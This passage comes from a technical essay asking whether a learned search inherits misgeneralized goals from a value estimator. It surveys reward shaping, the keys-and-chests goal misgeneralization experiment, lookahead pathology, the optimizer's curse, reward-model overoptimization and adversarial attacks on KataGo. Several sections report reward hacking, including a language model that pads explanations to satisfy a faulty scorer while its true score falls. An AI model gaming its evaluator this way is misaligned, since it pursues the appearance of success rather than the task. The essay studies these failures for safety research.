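They proved that a policy is optimal with these extra rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. This holds for any choice of potential, including a bad one. They also proved that no other form of shaping reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

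The reason is that the added terms cancel. Without discounting, a path through four states adds

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel, so with discounting, a path of T steps adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term vanishes if the path continues forever or ends in a state with a potential of zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), is the same for every plan that starts from the present state, so it cannot affect which plan is best. In contrast, a plain sum Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … keeps growing as long as the agent remains in a state with high potential.

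If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each position on the way to the goal, a move back subtracts the 3 that the move forward added, and going back and forth loses 2, as it did originally. In the three-state environment, staying in the instrumental state doesn't change the potential, so the agent gets only the true reward of −1 per step. A round trip raises the potential and then lowers it by the same amount, which leaves the average at 0.19.

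The optimal value function can itself serve as the potential. The shaped reward for a move is then, on average,

E[r + γV*(s′)] − V*(s),

which is the advantage of the move over the best one available. It is zero for the best move and negative for any other, so an agent could act perfectly without looking beyond the next step. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Bradley Knox and colleagues (2024) that considers using the optimal advantage as a reward. The best policies stay the same, whereas using V* itself can lead to the worst one. But Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly in a set of test environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. A likely reason is that errors in a potential cancel along a path, while errors in a directly learned advantage need not cancel and can add up around a loop.

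Many game-playing programs already use values in a form that is safe in this respect. They score a plan of T steps by adding up the discounted rewards along the way and then adding the discounted value of the final state:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T + γᵀV(s_T).

This is the Bellman equation applied T times. It ranks plans the same way as adding up r + γV(s′) − V(s) over their steps, since the intermediate values cancel and V(s₀) is the same for every plan. A learned search that used its estimator in this way would not favor plans just because they linger in valuable states along the path. However, it would need predicted rewards as well as values, and an error in the final value, which does not cancel, could still change its choice.

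Shaping also suggests that an inherited estimator might influence where learning starts without supplying the learner's goal. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no such rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates of action values. An old estimator used as the potential would therefore act only as a starting point, though it could be a poor one. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that how much shaping helps an agent explore depends on its initial value estimates and on the rewards from the environment, even though shaping never changes the ranking of policies. That guarantee assumes that the true reward still drives the learning, so it does not cover a search that selects plans by the estimator's scores alone.

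### Values that belong to an older policy

Even an exact value used in the right formula may describe how well the agent did before it could search.

Imagine that an agent comes to a bridge. Crossing it pays 10, falling off it pays −10, and a detour pays 3. The agent's old policy is clumsy and falls off 60% of the time, so the value of stepping onto the bridge is

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2.

The estimator has learned this number exactly. The agent then acquires a search that plans footsteps well enough to cross safely. If the search looks only as far as the start of the bridge, it compares −2 for the bridge with 3 for the detour, and the agent takes the detour. If it looks all the way across, it finds a sequence of steps that ends in a payoff of 10, and the agent crosses.

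Searching only part of the way across the bridge may not be enough. Suppose the two halves are equally dangerous to the old policy, so that it gets across each about 63% of the time. The old policy's value from the middle is about 2.6, so a search that stops there still chooses the detour, even though crossing is better for any agent that succeeds more than 65% of the time. A search that looks further relies less on the old policy. With discounting, it also gives less weight to the final value, and the usual error bounds for lookahead are based on this effect.

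The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how bad these mistakes can be. An agent that always picks the best next move according to the exact values of its old policy does at least as well as that policy from every state. The same is true if it plans several steps ahead with an accurate world model and scores plans by the formula above. The agent at the bridge misses a payoff of 10, but it never does worse than it did when it was clumsy. An exact estimate of an old policy's value can therefore make a search too cautious, but it does not by itself give the search a harmful goal.

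The theorem requires exact values in every state the search might evaluate. Training provides evidence only about the states the old policy visited, and a capable search can find plans that lead far from them.

### The keys-and-chests experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. They adapted a Procgen maze game, following a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett, and used the same rules as in the earlier key-collecting example. The agent was a network trained with PPO, and its actor and critic shared most of their layers.

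In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although only half of them could be useful. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

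A value estimator like the one in that example could easily produce this pattern. In the training mazes, a successful agent opened one chest for each key. With a discount factor of 0.999, the delay between picking up a key and using it barely reduced the discounted reward. A count of the keys would therefore have predicted a competent agent's return almost perfectly.

Langosco and colleagues offer a somewhat different explanation, that the agent learned to pursue keys because they are less sparse than the reward for opening chests but still correlate with it. Their results don't show which explanation is right. They did not look for a search inside the network or measure the value the critic assigned to a spare key, and they state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. They compared the critic with the actor only in CoinRun, where the two had learned different proxies. The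 experiment is good evidence that training can leave an agent with an excessive attraction to keys, which supports the third premise of the inheritance claim, but it provides no evidence that a search inherited this attraction from an estimator.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues later rebuilt the task in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) to find out what share of the training mazes had to be unusual to prevent the problem. Their ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the unusual ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, the agent kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of the training mazes were unusual. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that altering 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent most such failures.

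A small share of unusual mazes has little effect on training because failing them barely lowers the agent's average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and unusual mazes make up a share α of training, an agent that handles the ordinary mazes perfectly and fails the unusual ones completely loses at most α on average. Training that stops within α of the best possible score can therefore leave the wrong goal in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an alternative that concentrates training on mazes with high regret, meaning those where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return. When an algorithm calculated that best return exactly, their most flexible method prevented the failure even with very few unusual mazes in the original mix.

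When the method had to estimate the best return from experience, it used the highest return the agent had achieved in each maze, and it did worse on keys and chests than standard training. In mazes with few chests, the agent seldom achieves a high return by chance, so its past returns were again a poor guide to what a better policy could achieve. The method therefore underestimated how much the agent could improve in those mazes and gave it too little practice in the ones it most needed.

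A language model that nobody trained on such mazes shows hints of a similar attraction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the suboptimal ones were toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, but with about 100 pairs of runs this difference could easily be due to chance.

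The model may have learned from its training text that keys are usually useful in other settings, and applied that estimate here. It may instead have misread the grid or followed a routine of fetching the key first. We cannot tell from its moves alone whether it assigned any value to the key.

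## How much the evaluator decides in different kinds of search

The fourth premise of the inheritance claim is that the estimator's scores decide which plan the finished search keeps. Whether they do depends on the estimator's job, which can be to propose options, order them for the search to examine, score the states where lookahead stops, or make the final choice. The same error, such as scoring spare keys too highly, can determine the outcome in one of these jobs and only waste time in another.

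### Proposing options and choosing among them

A search cannot return a plan that it never considers. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a chain of states. One action moves the agent along the chain, every other action traps it in a dead end, and the only reward is at the end of the chain. Suppose a search samples m random sequences of n actions, with A actions available at each step. The probability that it samples the right sequence at least once is

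1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ.

With 10 actions and 1,000 random samples, the chance of sampling the sequence that reaches the reward is about 0.63 for sequences of three steps and about one in ten million for sequences of ten. A perfect world model and evaluator do not help, because the sampled sequences nearly always end in the trap and score zero. An agent that took the best next move according to the same evaluator would go straight to the reward.

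Practical planners therefore guide their sampling. In TD-MPC2, a leading planning algorithm that Chang and colleagues examine, some candidate plans are random and the rest come from a policy network trained to pick actions that the value estimator scores highly. The estimator thus affects the result before the search scores any plans. If it underrates some kind of action, the policy network will seldom produce actions of that kind, and the search will return the best of the other plans it considers.

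An evaluator that only makes the final choice has less freedom. In the robot experiment described earlier, a probe chose among courses of action that the robot's policy had proposed. A faulty probe could have picked a bad proposal, but nothing outside the proposals. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, deliberately restrict their planner in a similar way. It gives each plan τ a weight proportional to

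p(τ) exp(L(τ)/η),

where L(τ) is the plan's score, η is a constant, and p(τ) is the plan's probability before scoring, which depends largely on what the agent's trained policy would do. Suppose a habitual plan has a prior probability of 0.99 and a score of 1, and an unusual plan has a prior probability of 0.01 and a score of 3. A planner that drew plans according to these weights would pick the unusual one about 7% of the time with η at 1, and about 97% of the time with η at 0.25. How far an inherited estimator can override old habits therefore depends partly on the selection loop, and reward could push a learned loop in either direction. Sikchi and colleagues found that their agent learned poorly on a simulated walking task without the restriction.

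### Ordering the search

A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest route to a goal, uses its evaluator to decide what to examine next. For each state n it adds the cost of getting there, g(n), to an estimate of the cost still to come, h(n):

f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

A* repeatedly *expands* the state with the lowest f, meaning that it computes where each move from that state leads. It stops when the state with the lowest f is the goal. The estimate h is *admissible* if it never exceeds the true remaining cost.

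Suppose two routes lead from a start S to a goal G. One goes through A, and its two moves cost 2 each, for a total of 4. The other goes through B, C and D. Its first three moves cost 1 each and its last costs 3, for a total of 6. With exact estimates, f is 2 + 2 = 4 for A and 1 + 5 = 6 for B. A* expands S and A, reaches G at a cost of 4 and stops.

If h is instead zero everywhere, it is admissible but gives the search no information. B then has an f of 1, so A* expands it before A, and it also expands C and D before it stops. It expands five states instead of two but returns the same route. Pearl's *Heuristic Search Theory* surveys mathematical results on how the precision of such estimates affects the average amount of work a search does.

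An inadmissible estimate can change the route that A* returns. If h(A) is 5 instead of 2 and the other estimates stay exact, f is 7 for A and 6 for B, C and D, and also 6 for G by the lower route. A* therefore returns the route that costs 6 and never expands A. An overestimate of less than 2 would not have changed the result, because A* would still have expanded A before G. In general, if h never exceeds the true remaining cost by more than δ, the route that A* returns costs at most δ more than the cheapest one.

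For an agent that maximizes reward, the equivalent of an admissible estimate is one that never underrates what a state can still lead to. If the maze agent searched this way with such an estimate, the excessive score for spare keys would only slow the search. It would follow the key-collecting routes first, find that they opened few chests, and continue until no unfinished route looked better than the best complete one. But this would require counting the chests each route opened and having enough time to finish. Ivan Vendrov's illustrative network had only 50 sequential steps. A search that has to stop early returns the best route found so far, which depends on where it looked first.

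Monte Carlo tree search uses its evaluator for several jobs at once. In the most popular version, which Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) describe in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, the program starts from the present position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

Q + c √(log N / n).

Q is the average score from earlier visits to the position after the move, n is the number of those visits, N is the number of visits to the position before the move, and c is a constant. When the program reaches a new position, an evaluator scores it, and the program includes this score in the average of every position along the path. After a fixed number of rounds, the program plays the move with the highest average.

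The square-root term makes the program return to moves it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and a good move has an average of only 0.2 after 5 visits, because the evaluator underrates the positions it leads to. A worse move has an average of 0.6 after 95 visits. The good move's total is 0.2 + 0.96 = 1.16 and the worse move's is 0.6 + 0.22 = 0.82, so the program tries the good move next. Given unlimited time, the algorithm finds the best move, since it eventually reaches finished games and uses their actual results, but in the worst case the time it needs grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. Until then, the evaluator's errors affect both where the program looks and what it finally plays.

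### Scoring the states where lookahead stops

Most searches cannot follow every plan to its end. Those that look H steps ahead commonly use the scoring formula from the previous section, which adds the discounted value of the last state, γᴴV(s_H), to the discounted rewards along the way. Sikchi and colleagues give a bound on how much return an agent loses by planning this way instead of acting perfectly:

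loss ≤ 2/(1 − γᴴ) × [C + ε_p/2 + γᴴε_v].

Here ε_v is the value estimator's largest error in any state, measured against the value of the best possible play. The planning error ε_p is the amount by which the search falls short of the best H-step plan. C depends on the errors of the world model and is zero if the model is perfect. With a value error of 1 and no other errors, the bound falls quickly as the search looks further ahead:

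| Steps of lookahead (H) | Bound with γ = 0.9 | Bound with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 198 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 65 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 18.9 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 5.7 |

According to Chang and colleagues, a depth of three steps is common in practice. The effect of a given depth depends on the discount factor, γ. The agent in the keys-and-chests experiment trained with a γ of 0.999, so the value of the last state keeps 97% of its weight after 30 steps.

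The figures in the table hold for an agent that carries out all H steps of a plan before it makes another. Sikchi and colleagues state the bound for an agent that plans again after every step, but for such an agent it can fail. Suppose an agent can wait, at a cost of 1.6 per step, or set off along a free path to point A and then to point B, where it can stay at no cost. The best possible return is zero from every state. The estimator gives A a value of 1, and gives B and the starting point −1, so it is never wrong by more than 1. With γ at 0.9 and two steps of lookahead, waiting once and then going to A scores −1.6 + 0.81 = −0.79. Going to A and on to B scores −0.81. The agent waits, faces the same comparison on the next step, and waits forever. It loses 16, although the formula allows a loss of at most 8.5. (The theorem assumes that rewards are never negative, but adding 1.6 to every reward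 and 16 to every value leaves the comparisons unchanged.)

A looser bound covers an agent that keeps replanning. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2019) point out in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that choosing a move by looking H steps ahead is equivalent to looking one step ahead with an improved value function. That function is produced by replacing each state's value, H − 1 times, with the highest available sum of next reward and discounted next value. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the loss is at most 2γᴴε_v/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and a value error of 1, the bound is 18 for one step of lookahead, about 7 for ten and about 0.85 for thirty. Deeper lookahead still reduces the inherited estimator's influence, but more slowly than the table suggests.

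### Why depth helps only with predicted rewards

All of this assumes that the search knows the reward at each step. Sikchi and colleagues treat the reward function as exact, whereas a learned search would have to predict rewards. If its predictions are wrong by up to ε_r per step, they can change a plan's score by up to

ε_r(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9, the reward predictor's largest possible effect on the score grows from ε_r at one step of lookahead to 6.5ε_r at ten and 9.6ε_r at thirty. Over the same range, the value estimator's falls from 0.9ε_v to 0.35ε_v and then to 0.04ε_v. With deep lookahead, the choice of plan therefore depends mostly on the reward predictor, which may have learned proxies of its own.

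A network without a reward predictor can rank plans only by the value of the states they lead to. Discounting these values by γᴴ doesn't change the ranking, because it scales them all by the same factor. The estimator alone therefore determines the ranking at any search depth, and a deeper search reaches more states whose value it might overestimate.

The hypothetical maze agent illustrates both cases. Its search scored a route that gathered three keys at 2.4 and a route that opened a chest at 1. If the agent looks further ahead and finds a route with five keys, the estimator scores it at 4, and the chest falls further behind. Now suppose the agent also has an accurate reward predictor and only three keys are within reach. The chest route earns a reward of 1 on the third step, which is worth 0.81 after discounting. With five steps of lookahead, the three keys are worth 2.4 × 0.59, or about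 1.42, so the agent still goes for the keys. With eleven steps, they are worth about 0.75, so it chooses the chest.

### When deeper search chooses worse

Even accurate rewards may not help if lookahead is short and the estimator is unreliable in the states it has to score. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, added a search to agents that already played Atari games at a superhuman level, using the agents' learned value estimates. The search often lowered the agents' scores, even though an emulator supplied exact future states and rewards. In some games scores fell to the level of random play, and the drop was especially severe with one step of lookahead.

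In one frame of *Breakout*, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, the ball is falling and the paddle should move left. When the estimator rates the moves directly, it scores moving left highest. But when it rates the states the moves lead to, it scores the state after moving left lowest, so the search moves right. The trained agent had nearly always moved left in such situations, and its estimates for the states it rarely visited were too high. The search and the trained agent chose the same move only 18% of the time in *Breakout* and about 2% of the time in *Frostbite*.

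Hallak and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting a penalty from plans that begin with a move the original agent would not have made. The penalty depends on how much noisier the estimates for such plans are. With the correction, scores rose steadily as the search looked further ahead, and in several games they were more than double the original agents' scores.

These results complicate the incremental argument for inheritance. If a search lowers the agent's reward when it first connects to an estimator, training may weaken the connection. But Hallak and colleagues' agents did not learn while they searched. An agent that did would visit the states its estimator overrates and could correct the estimates. Hallak and colleagues also trained agents that used tree search from the start, and these did better than agents without it in several games. An evaluator that develops alongside the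 search may therefore be more useful to it than one finished beforehand.

Chang and colleagues found a similar problem in agents that keep learning. They added the same search procedure to two algorithms, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, which have similar designs and comparably accurate world models. Search improved TD-MPC2 on nearly every task but consistently made MR.Q worse. They traced the harm to overestimated values, and search helped when they used the lowest of several value estimates.

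Research on board games had found decades earlier that searching deeper can lead to worse moves, an effect known as *lookahead pathology*. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, studied a game invented by Judea Pearl. Each square of the board is randomly marked as a win for one player or the other. The players take turns dividing the board into equal parts and keeping one, and the last square left decides who wins. A natural evaluator for this game counts a player's winning squares. The program playing the game uses minimax search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and assumes that each player will choose the move that scores best for them.

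Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, simulated 3,200 games for each of several versions. In one version, players divided the board into five parts and seven moves remained. The program chose between a winning move and a losing one, so guessing would have been right half the time. It chose correctly in 59.4% of cases when looking one move ahead, but in only 53.8% when looking five moves ahead. With six moves of lookahead, it could search far enough to determine the outcome and always chose correctly.

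Deeper search did worse here even though it used better scores. In the version with two parts, choosing directly by the evaluator's scores was right 59% of the time with fifteen moves left and 95% with three left. Deeper search still did worse because minimax can magnify errors. Suppose a player has five moves, all of which lose, and the evaluator mistakes each losing position for a win 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one move will look like a win 41% of the time, and minimax will then treat the whole position as won. Nau proved that under certain conditions, when each position offers enough moves, searching deeper makes it increasingly likely that all moves receive the same score, which forces the program to choose at random.

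The effect disappears if neighbouring positions tend to be similarly strong. Nau tested this with a game that had the same rules but a board on which strength changed gradually from one position to the next. With five parts and seven moves left, the share of correct choices rose from 96.9% with one move of lookahead to 99.8% with five. This may help explain why deeper search usually improves play in chess.

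Early endings can also prevent the pathology. Nau reports Pearl's finding that, in one class of games, the pathology occurs unless the evaluator's error falls by more than half with each extra level of search, but disappears if the game can end at random points. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a game-playing program with two evaluators. The pathology appeared with the one that recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognized them at various levels. Early wins help in much the same way as predicted rewards, by giving the search actual outcomes to use in place of some estimates.

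Deeper search can also choose worse moves in real games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found situations where this happened in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. The puzzle has only one player, so the effect does not require an opponent. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary of this work, the effect is strongest when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and the evaluator gives only a few distinct scores.

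A maze agent would usually meet the condition that neighbouring states be similar, since a single step changes little. This would protect it against errors that vary randomly from state to state, but not against the evaluator's excessive score for spare keys, which recurs wherever there are keys to collect and always favours the same kind of route.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that Monte Carlo tree search can choose worse moves as it searches more, even with a perfect evaluator, in artificial games where one wrong move by the winning side loses the game. The proof requires a very large exploration constant, at least about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions. With a constant that large, the search divides its visits almost evenly among the moves, and its averages include many positions that competent players would never reach. They also observed this effect in experiments on a range of games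 from the same family. What a search selects for therefore depends on both the evaluator's scores and how the search combines them, so someone who examined only the evaluator could misjudge the search's objective.

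## What selection does to the evaluator's errors

Suppose a value estimator overrates plans as often as it underrates them, and by similar amounts. If an agent uses the estimates only to forecast how well it will do, the errors roughly cancel over many forecasts. They don't cancel if the agent scores a hundred plans and carries out the one with the highest score, because that plan usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the estimator overrates it. The fifth premise of the inheritance claim depends on this effect. Depending on the errors, the effect can be a mild nuisance or can eliminate the benefit of searching entirely.

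### The optimizer's curse

A plan's score is S = u + e, where u is the plan's true worth and e is the estimator's error. If every plan is worth exactly 0 and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest-scoring plan is still worth 0 and its score is the largest error. On average, this error is about 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000. It grows slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n) for n plans.

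*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that the disappointment can be substantial. It shrinks when the options differ more in true value. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original figures, the expected disappointment from choosing among three options is 0.85 when they are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are 1 apart, and only 0.07 when they are 3 apart, because the chooser then nearly always picks the best one.

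Now let true worth vary between plans as well, with the same normal distribution as the errors. The average worth of a plan with score s is

E[u | S = s] = s × σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²),

where σᵤ and σₑ are the standard deviations of worth and error. With equal spreads this is s/2.

| Plans compared | Winner's score, if all plans are worth 0 | Winner's score, if worth varies | Winner's true worth, if worth varies |
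|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The best-looking of 100 plans is worth only half what it seems to be worth. It is still far better than a plan picked at random, which would be worth 0, and it achieves about 70% of the value that choosing with perfect scores would. Comparing more plans keeps improving the result. This overestimate does harm when the agent has an alternative of known value. An agent that could have had a guaranteed 2 would give it up for a plan that scores 3.5 but is worth 1.8.

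### What shrinking the estimates can repair

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment that pulls unreliable estimates toward the average. In the example above, this means halving every score. The agent then expects the right amount but still picks the same plan. The adjustment changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar plan scores 2 with an error spread of 0.5, and a strange plan scores 3 with an error spread of 2. The adjustment shrinks the first score to 1.6 and the second to 0.6, so the agent picks the familiar plan.

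A trained value estimator already does much of this shrinking. Training that minimizes squared error pushes its estimates toward the average return across all the situations it can't distinguish, and that average is a shrunken estimate. If the estimator had unlimited training data and the search compared only plans like those in the data, the chosen plan would on average be worth its score. The curse therefore affects a learned search mainly where data were scarce or where the plans differ from anything the agent has done, as happened with Hallak and colleagues' Atari agents.

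### Heavy-tailed errors

If errors are normally distributed, about one plan in 3.5 million has an error above 5 standard deviations. Suppose instead that errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, and that an error's size exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. Then one plan in 200 has an error above 10, and one in 20,000 has an error above 100.

When true worth has a standard normal distribution, the average worth of a plan with score s is

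E[u | S = s] = −(d/ds) ln f(s),

where f is the probability density of the scores. With normal errors of the same spread, this gives s/2, as before. With the heavier errors, f falls roughly as 1/s³ for large s, and the formula gives about 3/s. A plan that scores 10 is worth about 0.3 on average, and a plan that scores 100 is worth about 0.03. The winner among 100 plans typically scores around 10 and the winner among 10,000 around 100, so the wider search makes the worse choice. A plan needs a huge error to score 100, and a true worth of 2 barely improves its chances, because an error of 98 is almost as rare as an error of 100.

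Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If errors are independent of true worth and have a sufficiently heavy tail compared with it, the average worth of plans scoring above a threshold approaches the average of all plans as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails, and true worth has no upper limit, that average instead grows without bound.

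The second result depends on the estimator's errors being independent of worth. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which worth is standard normal, the errors for plans worth between −1 and 1 are normal with a standard deviation of 2, and the estimator is exactly right about all other plans. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to plans worth between −1 and 1, and the average worth of the plans the search keeps stays below 1 however hard it selects.

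Rare errors can also make a search choose worse plans, even without a heavy tail. An estimator that is right about 999 plans in 1,000 and overrates the other by 10 has an average error of only 0.01. If true worth is standard normal, the winner among 10 plans is worth about 1.5 on average and the winner among 100 about 2.3. Among 1,000 plans, the chance that at least one is overrated is 63%, and the winner's average worth drops to 1.4. With 10,000 plans it rises slightly to 1.5, because about ten plans are overrated and the search picks the best of them.

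### Errors with a common cause

The maze agent scores spare keys too highly, which is a different kind of error because it follows from what a plan contains. The search can find it with only two candidate routes, if one has three keys and the other has a chest.

Shrinkage would fix this only if it cut the key route's score from 2.4 to below 1 while leaving the chest's score at 1. The training data gives no reason to do that, because scores based on keys are reliable in the training mazes. Averaging the scores of several estimators wouldn't help either if they all learned from the same mazes.

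Random errors can be averaged away if the noise is new each time a candidate is scored. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, studied searches that repeatedly modify a candidate and keep the new version if it scores better. If such a search stores its current candidate's score, the stored score drifts above the true quality because the search never rechecks a lucky result. Rescoring both versions at every comparison avoids this. But a learned estimator normally gives the same plan the same score every time, so rescoring the plan repeats the error.

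In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in a setting where they could compute the true score. A language model had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that mattered. They trained the model by reinforcement learning against various faulty scorers and also recorded the true score. One scorer checked whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. The faulty score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87.

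Scorers that randomly misread which features an explanation named only reduced the benefit of training, even though the noisiest of them made more mistakes than the scorer that ignored padding. Given two explanations of different quality, the noisiest random scorer preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with 21% for the scorer that ignored padding. In all ten replication runs, the model trained with the scorer that ignored padding ended with a lower true score than one trained on the true score, although the size of the difference varied a good deal.

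### Measurements with learned reward models

The closest well-studied equivalent of a selection loop with a fixed evaluator is *best-of-n* sampling. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a learned reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The standard early study is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained proxy models on its labels, and then optimized against the proxies. As they optimized harder, the gold score first rose and then fell, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

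d(α − βd), where d = √K and K = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution of selected answers differs from the distribution of the model's ordinary answers. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the gain peaks at d = α/(2β).

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that such a curve turns at most once as n grows, which would make the best n easy to find. The theorem is too broad as stated, but it holds if average true worth, plotted against the score, also turns at most once. In the example with rare errors of 10, that plot turns twice, which is why the winner's worth recovers at 10,000 plans.

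Choosing among more answers with a reward model can sharply reduce accuracy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers per question and used an open reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. These questions have known correct answers, so measuring the decline doesn't require a second reward model.

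More training data delays the decline, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The largest gold gain a proxy reached at any n grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

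These experiments show what selection does to an evaluator that receives no further correction. They are weaker evidence of how bad an inherited value estimator's errors would be, since that estimator would have learned from the agent's own returns and might keep learning.

### The Go positions that superhuman programs misjudge

KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program, combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones that it fails to defend until too late.

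Against KataGo without search, the opponent won all 1,048 games. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which already makes it much stronger than the best human players, the opponent won 95.7% of games. At 10 million positions, it still won 72%. More search helped KataGo but did not correct the misjudgement. One likely reason is that the network's own estimates steer the search away from the lines of play that would expose the danger. Unlike in the maze, an opponent here seeks out the misjudged positions. KataGo had presumably met them too rarely in games against itself to learn to judge them correctly.

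A search that continues until it proves the outcome can overcome a bad estimate. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a difficult problem with a rare pattern that a value network misjudged. One solver solved it after examining 46,557 positions and another after 522,342. But these problems concern whether a single group survives, which is much easier to prove than the outcome of a whole game.

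KataGo's developers began adding ring-shaped positions to its training in December 2022. *Beyond the Board* reports that a new attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 27% when it examined 65,536. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained another attacker that won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 positions per move. They also alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move.

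According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, work on blind spots continued through 2025. In August and September 2026, the main training run moved to transformers, a different type of network. These are stronger and more efficient, according to KataGo's training log, but the log contains nothing about ring-shaped groups. The change may not stop ring attacks, which also beat a transformer-based Go program that Tseng and colleagues had trained.

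### What limits the effect

A search that compares few plans is unlikely to find one that the evaluator badly overrates. In the example where one plan in 1,000 is overrated by 10, a search over ten plans includes one only about 1% of the time. A small learned search might compare no more than ten. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion for an agent with a fixed, misspecified objective. Under their conditions, high capability leads to catastrophe, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

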